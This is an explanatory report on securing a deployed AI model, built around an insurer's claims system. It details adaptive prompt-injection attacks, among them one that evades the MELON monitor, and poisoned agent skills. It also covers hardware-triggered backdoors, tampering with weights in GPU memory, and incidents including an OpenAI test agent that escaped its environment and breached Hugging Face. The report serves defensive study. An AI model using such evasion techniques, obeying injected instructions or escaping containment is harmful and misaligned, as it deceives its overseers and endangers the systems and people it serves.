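|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Succeeded in every case tested |
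| MetaSecAlign | Trains agents to resist injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

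Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1 per cent of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent.

The attack on MELON shows how knowledge of a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material probably caused it rather than the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. The attack evaded this check by telling the model to ignore the malicious instructions if it was only summarising. The agent then took the malicious action only in the normal run, so MELON found no match.

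Many successful injections got past filters because nothing in them looked like an attack. One presented deleting a file as a routine step required by company policy. An insurer's documents often describe required steps, so a filter strict enough to catch this kind of injection would also stop many honest claims. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, because filters are easy to add and block the common attacks.

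In a selected set of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. The opposite was true for image classifiers, where algorithms that needed little computation outperformed people. An insurer that tests its claims model only with an automated tool may therefore miss attacks that a patient fraudster would find.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power and feedback. The automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A garage that sends estimates to an insurer gets much less information. But anyone can download some of these filters, so an attacker who guesses which one the insurer uses can practise on a private copy, and the insurer will see only the finished attack. Nasr and colleagues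 also tested different defences on different tasks, so the table can't show which defence is best.

Some developers have responded by changing how they test. Anthropic cites the paper in its September system card as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of attacks, and reports results against attackers that refine their methods. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The new tests don't restore the protection that the 12 defences had appeared to give.

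### Success rates and the number of attempts

OpenAI reports that few prompt injections succeed against its recent models in tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99 per cent for resisting direct injections, which the user types, and 97.13 per cent for indirect ones, which are in material the model reads. In August, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones had succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic notes that these are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

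A company also needs to know how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A score of 97.13 per cent implies that p is about 2.87 per cent. Ten attempts would then give the attacker a 25 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts would raise that to 95 per cent.

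Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others and attackers learn from failure. The security firm Gray Swan tested an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 100. A company can't reliably calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, so it should ask the developer for both.

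An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of task the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Later models did much better on similar tests. Gray Swan's current benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models in public competitions. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases after one attempt and 1.0 per cent after 15, even without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The best result from another developer's model was 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. But the figures depend on which attacks are in the set. The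 Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a success rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 at its release. The rate was 4.8 per cent in the September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

Anthropic's adaptive tests produced far higher rates. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later trained a stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran both attackers with and without its probes, which inspect material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

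| Model, with extended reasoning | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate against the same model, Opus 5, rose from under 3 per cent in one test to over 90 per cent in the other, when the attacker improved. The probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. Probes like these would help an insurer if each fraudster tried once or twice, but much less if someone could try 200 times without consequences.

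All the successful attacks in the stronger test of Fable 5.1 were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect requests that might involve hacking and sends them to Opus 4.8, which received about 64 per cent of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Those requests may have been easier to resist, but the result still suggests that a safeguard against misuse weakened the protection against injection. A company that routes some requests to a cheaper or older model should test that model as well.

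Anthropic calls the coding test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the exact scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its model, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. In tests where models used a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

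Developers choose and publish most of these tests themselves. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is an outside comparison that attacks models during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had attacked successfully. PromptArmor works in AI security and has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to office work than those in most other tests.

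The insurer faces attempts from many people as well as from one persistent fraudster. If 1,000 documents a year contain hidden instructions, an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent means about one wrong result a year, and 3 per cent means about 30. The insurer can't choose the success rate, but it can limit the attempts. For example, once a filter has found hidden text in a garage's estimate, the insurer could send all later claims from that garage to a person.

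### Malicious agent skills

Prompt injection usually arrives in material that a company has reason to distrust, but companies also install instructions for their agents on purpose. A skill, for example, is a package of written guidance, example code and scripts for a certain kind of task, such as editing presentations. Developers download skills from public marketplaces, one of which lists more than 631,000 skills and requires no security review.

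In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a coding agent loads a malicious skill. Their attack puts harmful code in the examples and configuration templates in the skill's documentation, rather than using direct commands. It exploits the fact that agents tend to copy examples and run them. A typical example might process a PDF correctly while also sending the machine's passwords to a server whose name sounds like an internal company service.

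The researchers wrote 81 malicious skills by hand and used Claude Opus 4.6 to expand them to 1,070. They gave each one to eight combinations of agent software and model, with a routine request to process a file. Between 11.6 and 33.5 per cent of the skills got the agent to write the harmful code, and the agent also ran it in 2.3 to 27.1 per cent of cases. In the best-defended combination, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, plain written commands never worked, but the agent ran the code from disguised examples 2.3 per cent of the time.

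Only one skill ran on all three models tested in Claude Code. It contained a nine-line script that configured pip, the standard tool for installing Python software, to look for packages on the attacker's server as well as the usual one. The models treated this as ordinary setup work. If one of the insurer's engineers used such a skill, the claims model would not be affected immediately, but the next time the engineer installed a training library, the attacker could supply an altered version and use it to plant a backdoor.

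The software around the model made a large difference. GLM-4.7 ran 2.4 per cent of the malicious examples in Claude Code, which reviews actions and permissions, and 27.1 per cent in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own judgement. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 2.3 to 10.7 per cent, probably because it ran code in OpenHands that it had only written in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues conclude that protection like Claude Code's is nearly redundant for a well-trained model, because Sonnet ran only five skills in OpenHands that it had refused in Claude Code. That conclusion seems too strong given the rise in Sonnet's overall rate.

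A scanner that examined the skills without running them caught 90.7 per cent of them. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past at least one model's own defences. Using several models to check a skill could help, since only 1.6 per cent of the skills got past all three models in Claude Code. However, the attacker had not designed the skills to fool all three at once, as an adaptive attacker would try to do.

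The experiment assumes that the agent has found and loaded the malicious skill, so its attack rates apply only once that has happened. Two of the eight combinations also failed for technical reasons in more than 60 per cent of runs, so their measured attack rates are too low. The developers of the four agent products each confirmed one weakness, and two released fixes. After OpenHands added a warning to its system prompt that content from code repositories is untrusted, its agent refused all three attacks that had previously worked. Three attacks are too few to establish much, and the tests by Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knew about the warning could write attacks that get past it.

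### Limiting what the model may do

Training, prompts and filters are all meant to make a model recognise bad instructions. Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes injection in an agent with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem". On this view, the insurer would spend less effort judging whether a sentence in a repair estimate is malicious and more on deciding which actions the model may take after reading any estimate.

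Progent, one such system, checks every action against written rules before the agent carries it out. A rule might let the agent issue payments only to the bank account already on the claimant's file. Ordinary software performs the check, so no wording in the estimate can create an exception.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compared this approach with the others by running adaptive attacks on ten defences based on prompts, filters or system design. Five of them had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The adaptive attacks worked against four of those five, and only Progent withstood them. This result is encouraging for permission systems, but researchers have tested them against adaptive attackers far less than they have tested filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues that confidence in permission systems is therefore premature.

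Other designs track where information came from. Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In general, software that uses this technique labels data by its source and keeps the labels attached as the agent works. If a payment amount came from a garage's PDF, the software can require a person to approve the amount, even after the agent has copied it into a summary.

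*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence that separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools, and it can only return values for the program to use. A hidden instruction can therefore change a value but can't add a step. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. It has trouble when the right next step depends on what a document contains, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email.

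Products often combine the two approaches. In Anthropic's auto mode, probes inspect inputs and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions. In browser tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. But Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode. The classifier is also a trained model, so an attacker might fool it in a way that could not work on a fixed rule.

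Permissions can't prevent misuse of an action the model needs to take. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran in a sandbox that stopped it from changing files outside its workspace. Qu and colleagues still got it to write harmful package settings files, because such files belong in the workspace. The insurer has the same problem with its claims model. Its software can reject every output except the three queue names, but one of those has to be "pay at once", so an attacker could still try to make the model choose it.

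The insurer could reduce that risk by having one model copy the amount, date and part numbers from each estimate into a form, and ordinary software or a second model choose the queue from the form alone. A sentence can't fit into a field that accepts only a number. The second step would also lose details that an honest claimant may have explained in words, such as why a repair was unusually expensive, so more of those claims would go to a person. A dishonest garage could still enter a false price, but the insurer can check it against other estimates, as it did before it used AI.

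## Checking that the deployed model is the intended one

The insurer's tests and limits apply only to the model its engineers approved. If an administrator has since swapped the checkpoint, the test results mean very little. With cryptography, the insurer can easily and reliably compare the files on its servers with the files it approved. It is harder to confirm that the weights in a running server's memory still match those files.

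### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. A tiny change to the file gives a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by only one bit, begins 185f8db32271fe25.

By trial and error, an attacker would need about 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number, to build a malicious checkpoint with the same hash as the approved one. Nobody has published a practical shortcut.

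If the insurer keeps the hash in the same folder as the checkpoint, however, someone who can replace the checkpoint can also replace the hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. The insurer must get the public key from a source it trusts, or an attacker could sign the altered file with a different private key and supply the public key that matches it.

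### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of several files. They include the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing them together, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

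1. The signer's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. The user's software checks that the signature matches the manifest and comes from the expected signer.
5. It hashes the files again and compares each result with the manifest.

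For very large models, the software can hash parts of a file in parallel. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory. The second check would catch a model that was swapped after the download.

Suppose the insurer's checkpoint has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, which makes 16 gigabytes, split into four files. An attacker changes one byte in the third file. The attacker can then try to hide the change, with these results:

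| What the attacker does | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| Changes one byte and nothing else | Fails, because the third file's hash differs from the manifest |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | Fails, because the signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Also signs the new manifest with the attacker's own key | Fails if the insurer accepts only approved signers |
| Signs the new manifest with the insurer's stolen key | Passes |
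| Restores an old checkpoint that the insurer once signed | Passes, unless the insurer also checks the version |

A failed check does not show whether an attacker or a faulty disk altered the model, or how much its behaviour has changed. The insurer should load a trusted copy and keep the altered one for investigators.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original developer's signature won't match the finished claims model. CoSAI advises anyone who modifies a model to sign the new version. The insurer would therefore verify the checkpoint it downloads, fine-tune it, and sign the result.

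### Protecting the signing key

A company that signs models with the same private key for years has to keep that key secret the whole time. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, offers an alternative. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer proves an identity, such as a developer's account or an automated training process, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore logs the event, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

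A rogue insider with the right account could sign a bad model in the company's name, and Sigstore's log would record the signature. Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop such releases, but it helps only if someone at the company reads it and notices an unexpected signature.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its paper *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A customer downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free verification tool. NVIDIA also recommends checking the hash of the tool itself, because an attacker could publish a fake one under a similar name.

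NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature can't reveal earlier tampering inside the company. CoSAI recommends an additional signature at the end of training, since a malicious insider could alter the model between training and publication. The catalogue also includes a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but a customer would need a hash or signature from Meta to check whether it matches Meta's release.

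The status of signing at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, is less clear. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes signing as integrated into Kaggle in one passage, but as an experiment and a prototype in others. In the prototype, Kaggle signed models automatically during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format, describes Kaggle as "actively adopting" it.

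Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, does not appear to have introduced automatic signing in 2026. Sigstore named it only as a site where developers could integrate the tool. A developer can still upload a signature as an extra file, but the insurer cannot count on finding one. Without one, the insurer can at least record the model's hashes at download to detect later changes.

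CoSAI proposes three levels of maturity for companies that adopt signing:

- **Basic integrity.** A signature ties the model's files to whoever signed them.
- **Lineage.** Linked signatures show which models came from which. If a developer discovered a backdoor in a base model, the insurer could find every model it had built from that checkpoint.
- **Structured statements.** The signer adds details such as the training data, the process and test results. The insurer's software could then refuse any model whose training data came from an unapproved source.

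CoSAI gives no figures for how many attacks each level would prevent. The first level provides most of the protection against a swapped checkpoint, while the other two mainly help a company choose models and investigate incidents.

### A valid signature on a bad model

Google (2025) presents signing as a way to verify that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This is true only if nobody tampered with the model before the developers signed it or stole their key. Attackers have published malicious software packages with valid provenance, and could do the same with a model.

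A signature also cannot show that the training data was clean or that the supplier is honest, because a developer can sign a backdoored model. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and tells developers to test their models as well.

Signed test results have a similar limit. If a supplier signs a statement that its model scored 95 per cent on a fraud test, the insurer can prove who made the claim but not that it is true. Under CoSAI's approach, each customer decides which signers to trust, and trusts them less if a claim turns out to be false. This works best with suppliers who have a reputation to lose.

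Identical files can behave differently on different machines. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes a model that ran a command on an Apple computer but behaved normally on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with the same weights. Processors round numbers slightly differently, partly because they add them in different orders. CertiK trained the model so that this difference switched the harmful behaviour on or off. An insurer that tests its model on an engineer's laptop and then deploys it on a rented GPU could miss such a backdoor, even though every hash would match. CertiK recommends testing the model on the hardware that will run it.

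### File scanning and safer formats

Attackers can hide malicious code in files that use Python's pickle format, which has long been a common way to save model weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and when an engineer loads the file, those instructions can call almost any function on the machine.

A file scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags dangerous ones, such as a call that starts another program. It can miss a dangerous function that is not on its list. It may also fail to scan a damaged file, even though Python would run the instructions before the damage.

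Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file has a short header that gives the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the numbers in those tables. The loading software only has to copy the numbers into memory. CoSAI mentions a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a company could enforce when it verifies a model.

The insurer should still check the rest of the download, because some models need extra Python files to run and safetensors does not make those files safe. Before releasing open-source models, NVIDIA periodically reviews the code that loads and runs them for known backdoors and vulnerabilities. A signature would show that this code had not changed since the developer signed it, but someone has to read or scan the code to learn what it does.

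### From the file to the weights in memory

Verification ends when the server loads the model. In an October 2026 report, the security company Eclypsium described an "integrity gap" between the trusted file and the running model, which affects the system prompt as well as the weights (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

Possible routes for tampering with a deployed model include firmware, drivers, memory controllers and the small processors that administrators use to manage servers remotely. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, adds counterfeit chips and memory faults to the hardware risks.

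*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two attacks that Eclypsium demonstrated. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings.

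Eclypsium sells protection for firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in this risk. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration, but replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The attacks also assume that an intruder already controls a highly privileged part of the machine. They are good evidence that a file check cannot protect a running model from such an intruder, but they don't show how often intruders gain that control.

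An attacker may not need control of the operating system. In Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, another security company, Stealthium, describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory. The module used a technique called rank-one model editing. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. The edit replaces W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers, so the layer's output changes from Wx to

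Wx + u(v · x).

The attacker chooses v so that v · x is large when the text concerns one subject, such as a particular garage, and close to zero otherwise. The attacker then chooses u to determine how the answer changes. The insurer's model could then favour that garage and treat nearly all other claims as before.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools designed for ordinary processors miss this attack because the change happens on the GPU. They too describe a problem that their company sells a product to solve. The product traces each GPU operation to the Python code that requested it, and they are working on a way to detect the weight changes directly.

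The insurer could also copy the weights back from the GPU at intervals and hash them. It would have to compare the result with a hash taken just after loading, because the software may convert the weights to another number format during loading. But an attacker who controls the operating system could return a clean copy to the checking program. To limit that risk, the insurer needs evidence from the hardware itself.

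### Attestation and confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a machine, called a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system can't read or alter. The hardware can also provide attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how companies can combine the two to run AI models. For the insurer's rented server, the process could work like this:

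1. The insurer encrypts its signed checkpoint and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. As the rented machine starts, its hardware hashes the boot software, the operating system of the protected environment and the program that runs the model. These hashes are its measurements.
3. The key server sends a random number. The hardware signs this number together with the measurements, so an attacker cannot reuse an old report.
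4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurements match the software the insurer approved. It checks the GPU in a similar way.
5. If everything matches, the key server releases the decryption key to the protected environment only.
6. The program inside decrypts the checkpoint, verifies its signature and loads the model.

The last step is to connect the hardware evidence to the model. Attestation alone may show only that an approved program is running. If that program loads any file it finds in a folder, an administrator could still swap the checkpoint.

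Most of the computation happens on a GPU, so the protection has to extend to it. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can create their own protected environment and exchange encrypted data with the main processor. NVIDIA publishes a reference design that combines these GPUs with protected processors to keep both weights and data hidden from the host machine. Protecting the largest models is harder because they need many GPUs. In a 2025 conference talk, *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, Egan listed secure connections between chips, protection of their memory and efficient attestation among the problems that still needed work.

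Developers can use the same method to send a confidential model to a customer's own servers. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, sets the conditions for releasing the model's weights. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation) explains that only an approved serving program should get access to them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The demonstration therefore shows how the rules would work, but does not test them on real hardware.

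### What the hardware has to get right

The insurer has to trust the chipmaker to build hardware that measures software correctly and keeps its signing keys secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who obtains one of those keys can forge the evidence. The approved software must also be secure, because the hardware will still attest to a program that has a security hole. The protection covers the model only while it runs, so a thief could still copy the weights from an unencrypted backup.

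Researchers have shown that some of these assumptions can fail. In December 2024, a team from KU Leuven and other universities published BadRAM, an attack on AMD's protected environments that used about $10 of equipment. They altered a small chip on a memory module so that the module reported more memory than it had. Two addresses could then lead to the same memory cell, which let an attacker bypass the processor's access rules and fake an attestation report. AMD responded with firmware updates.

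In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory. They placed a device that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same value at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, and they used these repetitions to work out secret keys. With a stolen attestation key, they could make software running outside any protected environment appear to be inside one. They also used the keys to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

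TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks. That exclusion may be a problem for an insurer that rents its servers and wants protection from the provider's own staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that the top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights, which are meant to resist the most capable attackers, require the environment to protect against physical attacks.

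Confidential computing is still useful against remote intruders and other customers on the same machine. It would probably make an attack through the host's operating system, like those Eclypsium describes, much harder. It would do less against Stealthium's malicious Python module, which could run inside the protected environment as part of the insurer's software. If someone added the module after the insurer approved the software, the measurements would change and the key server would not release the key. But if the module was already there when the insurer recorded the approved measurements, every check would pass.

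### Signing needs no personal data

Privacy settings do not affect a signature check, because the software reads only the model's files, their signature and a public key. The check would give the same result if the insurer deleted its logs every night, masked claimants' names or chose a provider that offers zero data retention.

Sigstore's public log may identify the signer by an employee's email address, which can be personal data. The insurer can avoid publishing the address by signing under the identity of an automated process or by running a private log. If the insurer retrains the model to erase someone's data after a privacy request, the new checkpoint needs a new signature. Verification works the same way in both cases.

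Confidential computing is different because it can protect both the model and the people whose data the model processes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat confidential data and confidential models as two aspects of the technology, "independent of each other, but not mutually exclusive". To protect the data, the insurer encrypts each claim before sending it to the rented server, and only the protected environment can decrypt it, so the provider's staff cannot read a claimant's medical history. If the insurer can also audit the program, it can confirm that the program does not save or copy claims elsewhere.

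Data privacy and model integrity need separate designs because insurance claims and model weights reach the protected environment by different routes. An insurer that protects only the claims could keep every medical record secret and still run an unverified model checkpoint in that environment.

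## Incident reports and surveys of attacks on corporate AI

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. In the incidents that companies have made public, intruders mostly targeted passwords, accounts and the ordinary software around a model. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider altering the weights of a model in commercial use, although many such cases would probably never become public.

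### Malicious models and abandoned names

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code on a user's machine. One opened a connection to an outside server, whose owner could then run commands on any machine that loaded the model. A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them because their pickle files were damaged. Hugging Face removed both models within a day.

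The files are well documented because other people could download and examine them, but much less is known about their effects. Neither company identified a victim, and some of the uploads looked like researchers' tests. The attackers did not need to alter any weights, since the code would have given them access to whatever the user's machine could reach, including personal data.

An attacker can also take over a trusted name. Many programs find a model on Hugging Face by its developer's name and its own name. If the developer deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks tried this in September 2025. Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still offered some models whose developers had deleted their accounts. By uploading replacements, the researchers gained access to the environments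 in which the models ran. This was a demonstration and exposed nobody's data. The insurer can protect itself by requesting one exact version of a model instead of whatever is at that address, or by keeping its own copy and checking the hash.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Over one weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems by uploading a malicious dataset and exploiting flaws in the software that processes datasets, then gave themselves more privileges and stole credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The agents ran on models from OpenAI, which disclosed their involvement on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had been testing an AI system that escaped its test environment.

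Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but it was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customers' data. It later published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, so this is one of the better-documented cases.

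The finding about public models matters to everyone who downloads from the site, but it depends on what the investigators examined. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may have had the access to publish an unauthorised package even if there wasn't one. An insurer that recorded its model's hash before July could check whether the file on the site had changed, but without that hash it would have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

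### The Miasma worm

In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread among software developers and got past provenance checks. A worm is a program that uses each victim to reach the next. This one began with 32 packages that the software company Red Hat distributes through npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The attackers took over the automated process that builds and publishes the packages, according to SecuriTricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's investigation. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports that they added unreviewed changes that requested the process's publishing credentials.

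The harmful packages therefore carried valid provenance, which correctly recorded that Red Hat's own process had published them. Installing one also ran a program that searched the machine for passwords and keys to GitHub, npm and the large cloud services. The SANS Internet Storm Center reported that in an earlier wave of attacks by a related worm, 42 packages displayed forged Sigstore badges on npm's website. It advised developers to pin exact versions and check hashes instead of relying on the badges.

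Miasma then spread directly through projects on GitHub, which hosts software code. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes files that attackers used a stolen account to add to a Microsoft project called durabletask. The files made Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the code editor VS Code run the password stealer when a developer opened the project or started a session. For Cursor, another coding tool, the attackers wrote an instruction for its AI agent to run the same program as part of the project's setup, which is an example of prompt injection in a real attack.

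On 19 May the attackers had used the same account to contaminate Microsoft's durabletask package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Seventeen days later, either Microsoft had still not replaced the stolen credentials or the attackers had stolen the new ones too.

On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in less than two minutes, but they may not all have contained the worm. NSFOCUS describes only one malicious change in detail, and Microsoft told The Hacker News (2026) that it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated. Microsoft also notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected tools.

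NSFOCUS reports no altered model, but one of the disabled repositories was called llm-fine-tuning, and stolen cloud keys could give attackers access to the storage where a company keeps its checkpoints. The worm also collected data stored in browsers, which can include personal data. There is no public count of the people affected.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. The agents got in through vulnerabilities in other companies' business software, which Anthropic used for sales and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents needed less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages (Yildirim,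 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it differently. It said Cathedral tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed, then reached limited parts of the company's sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic also said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic added that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

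The two companies also disagree about what the intrusion means. Cathedral called it a warning for every company in America. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it had done, which the programme's rules required it to do. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request. He judged that the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

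Both companies have an interest in how people see the incident, but their accounts agree on the main facts. Cathedral exposed personal data, including salary records and job offers, but there is no sign that it altered a model. The Slack messages included discussions of advanced models, which could help a thief or saboteur plan a later attack.

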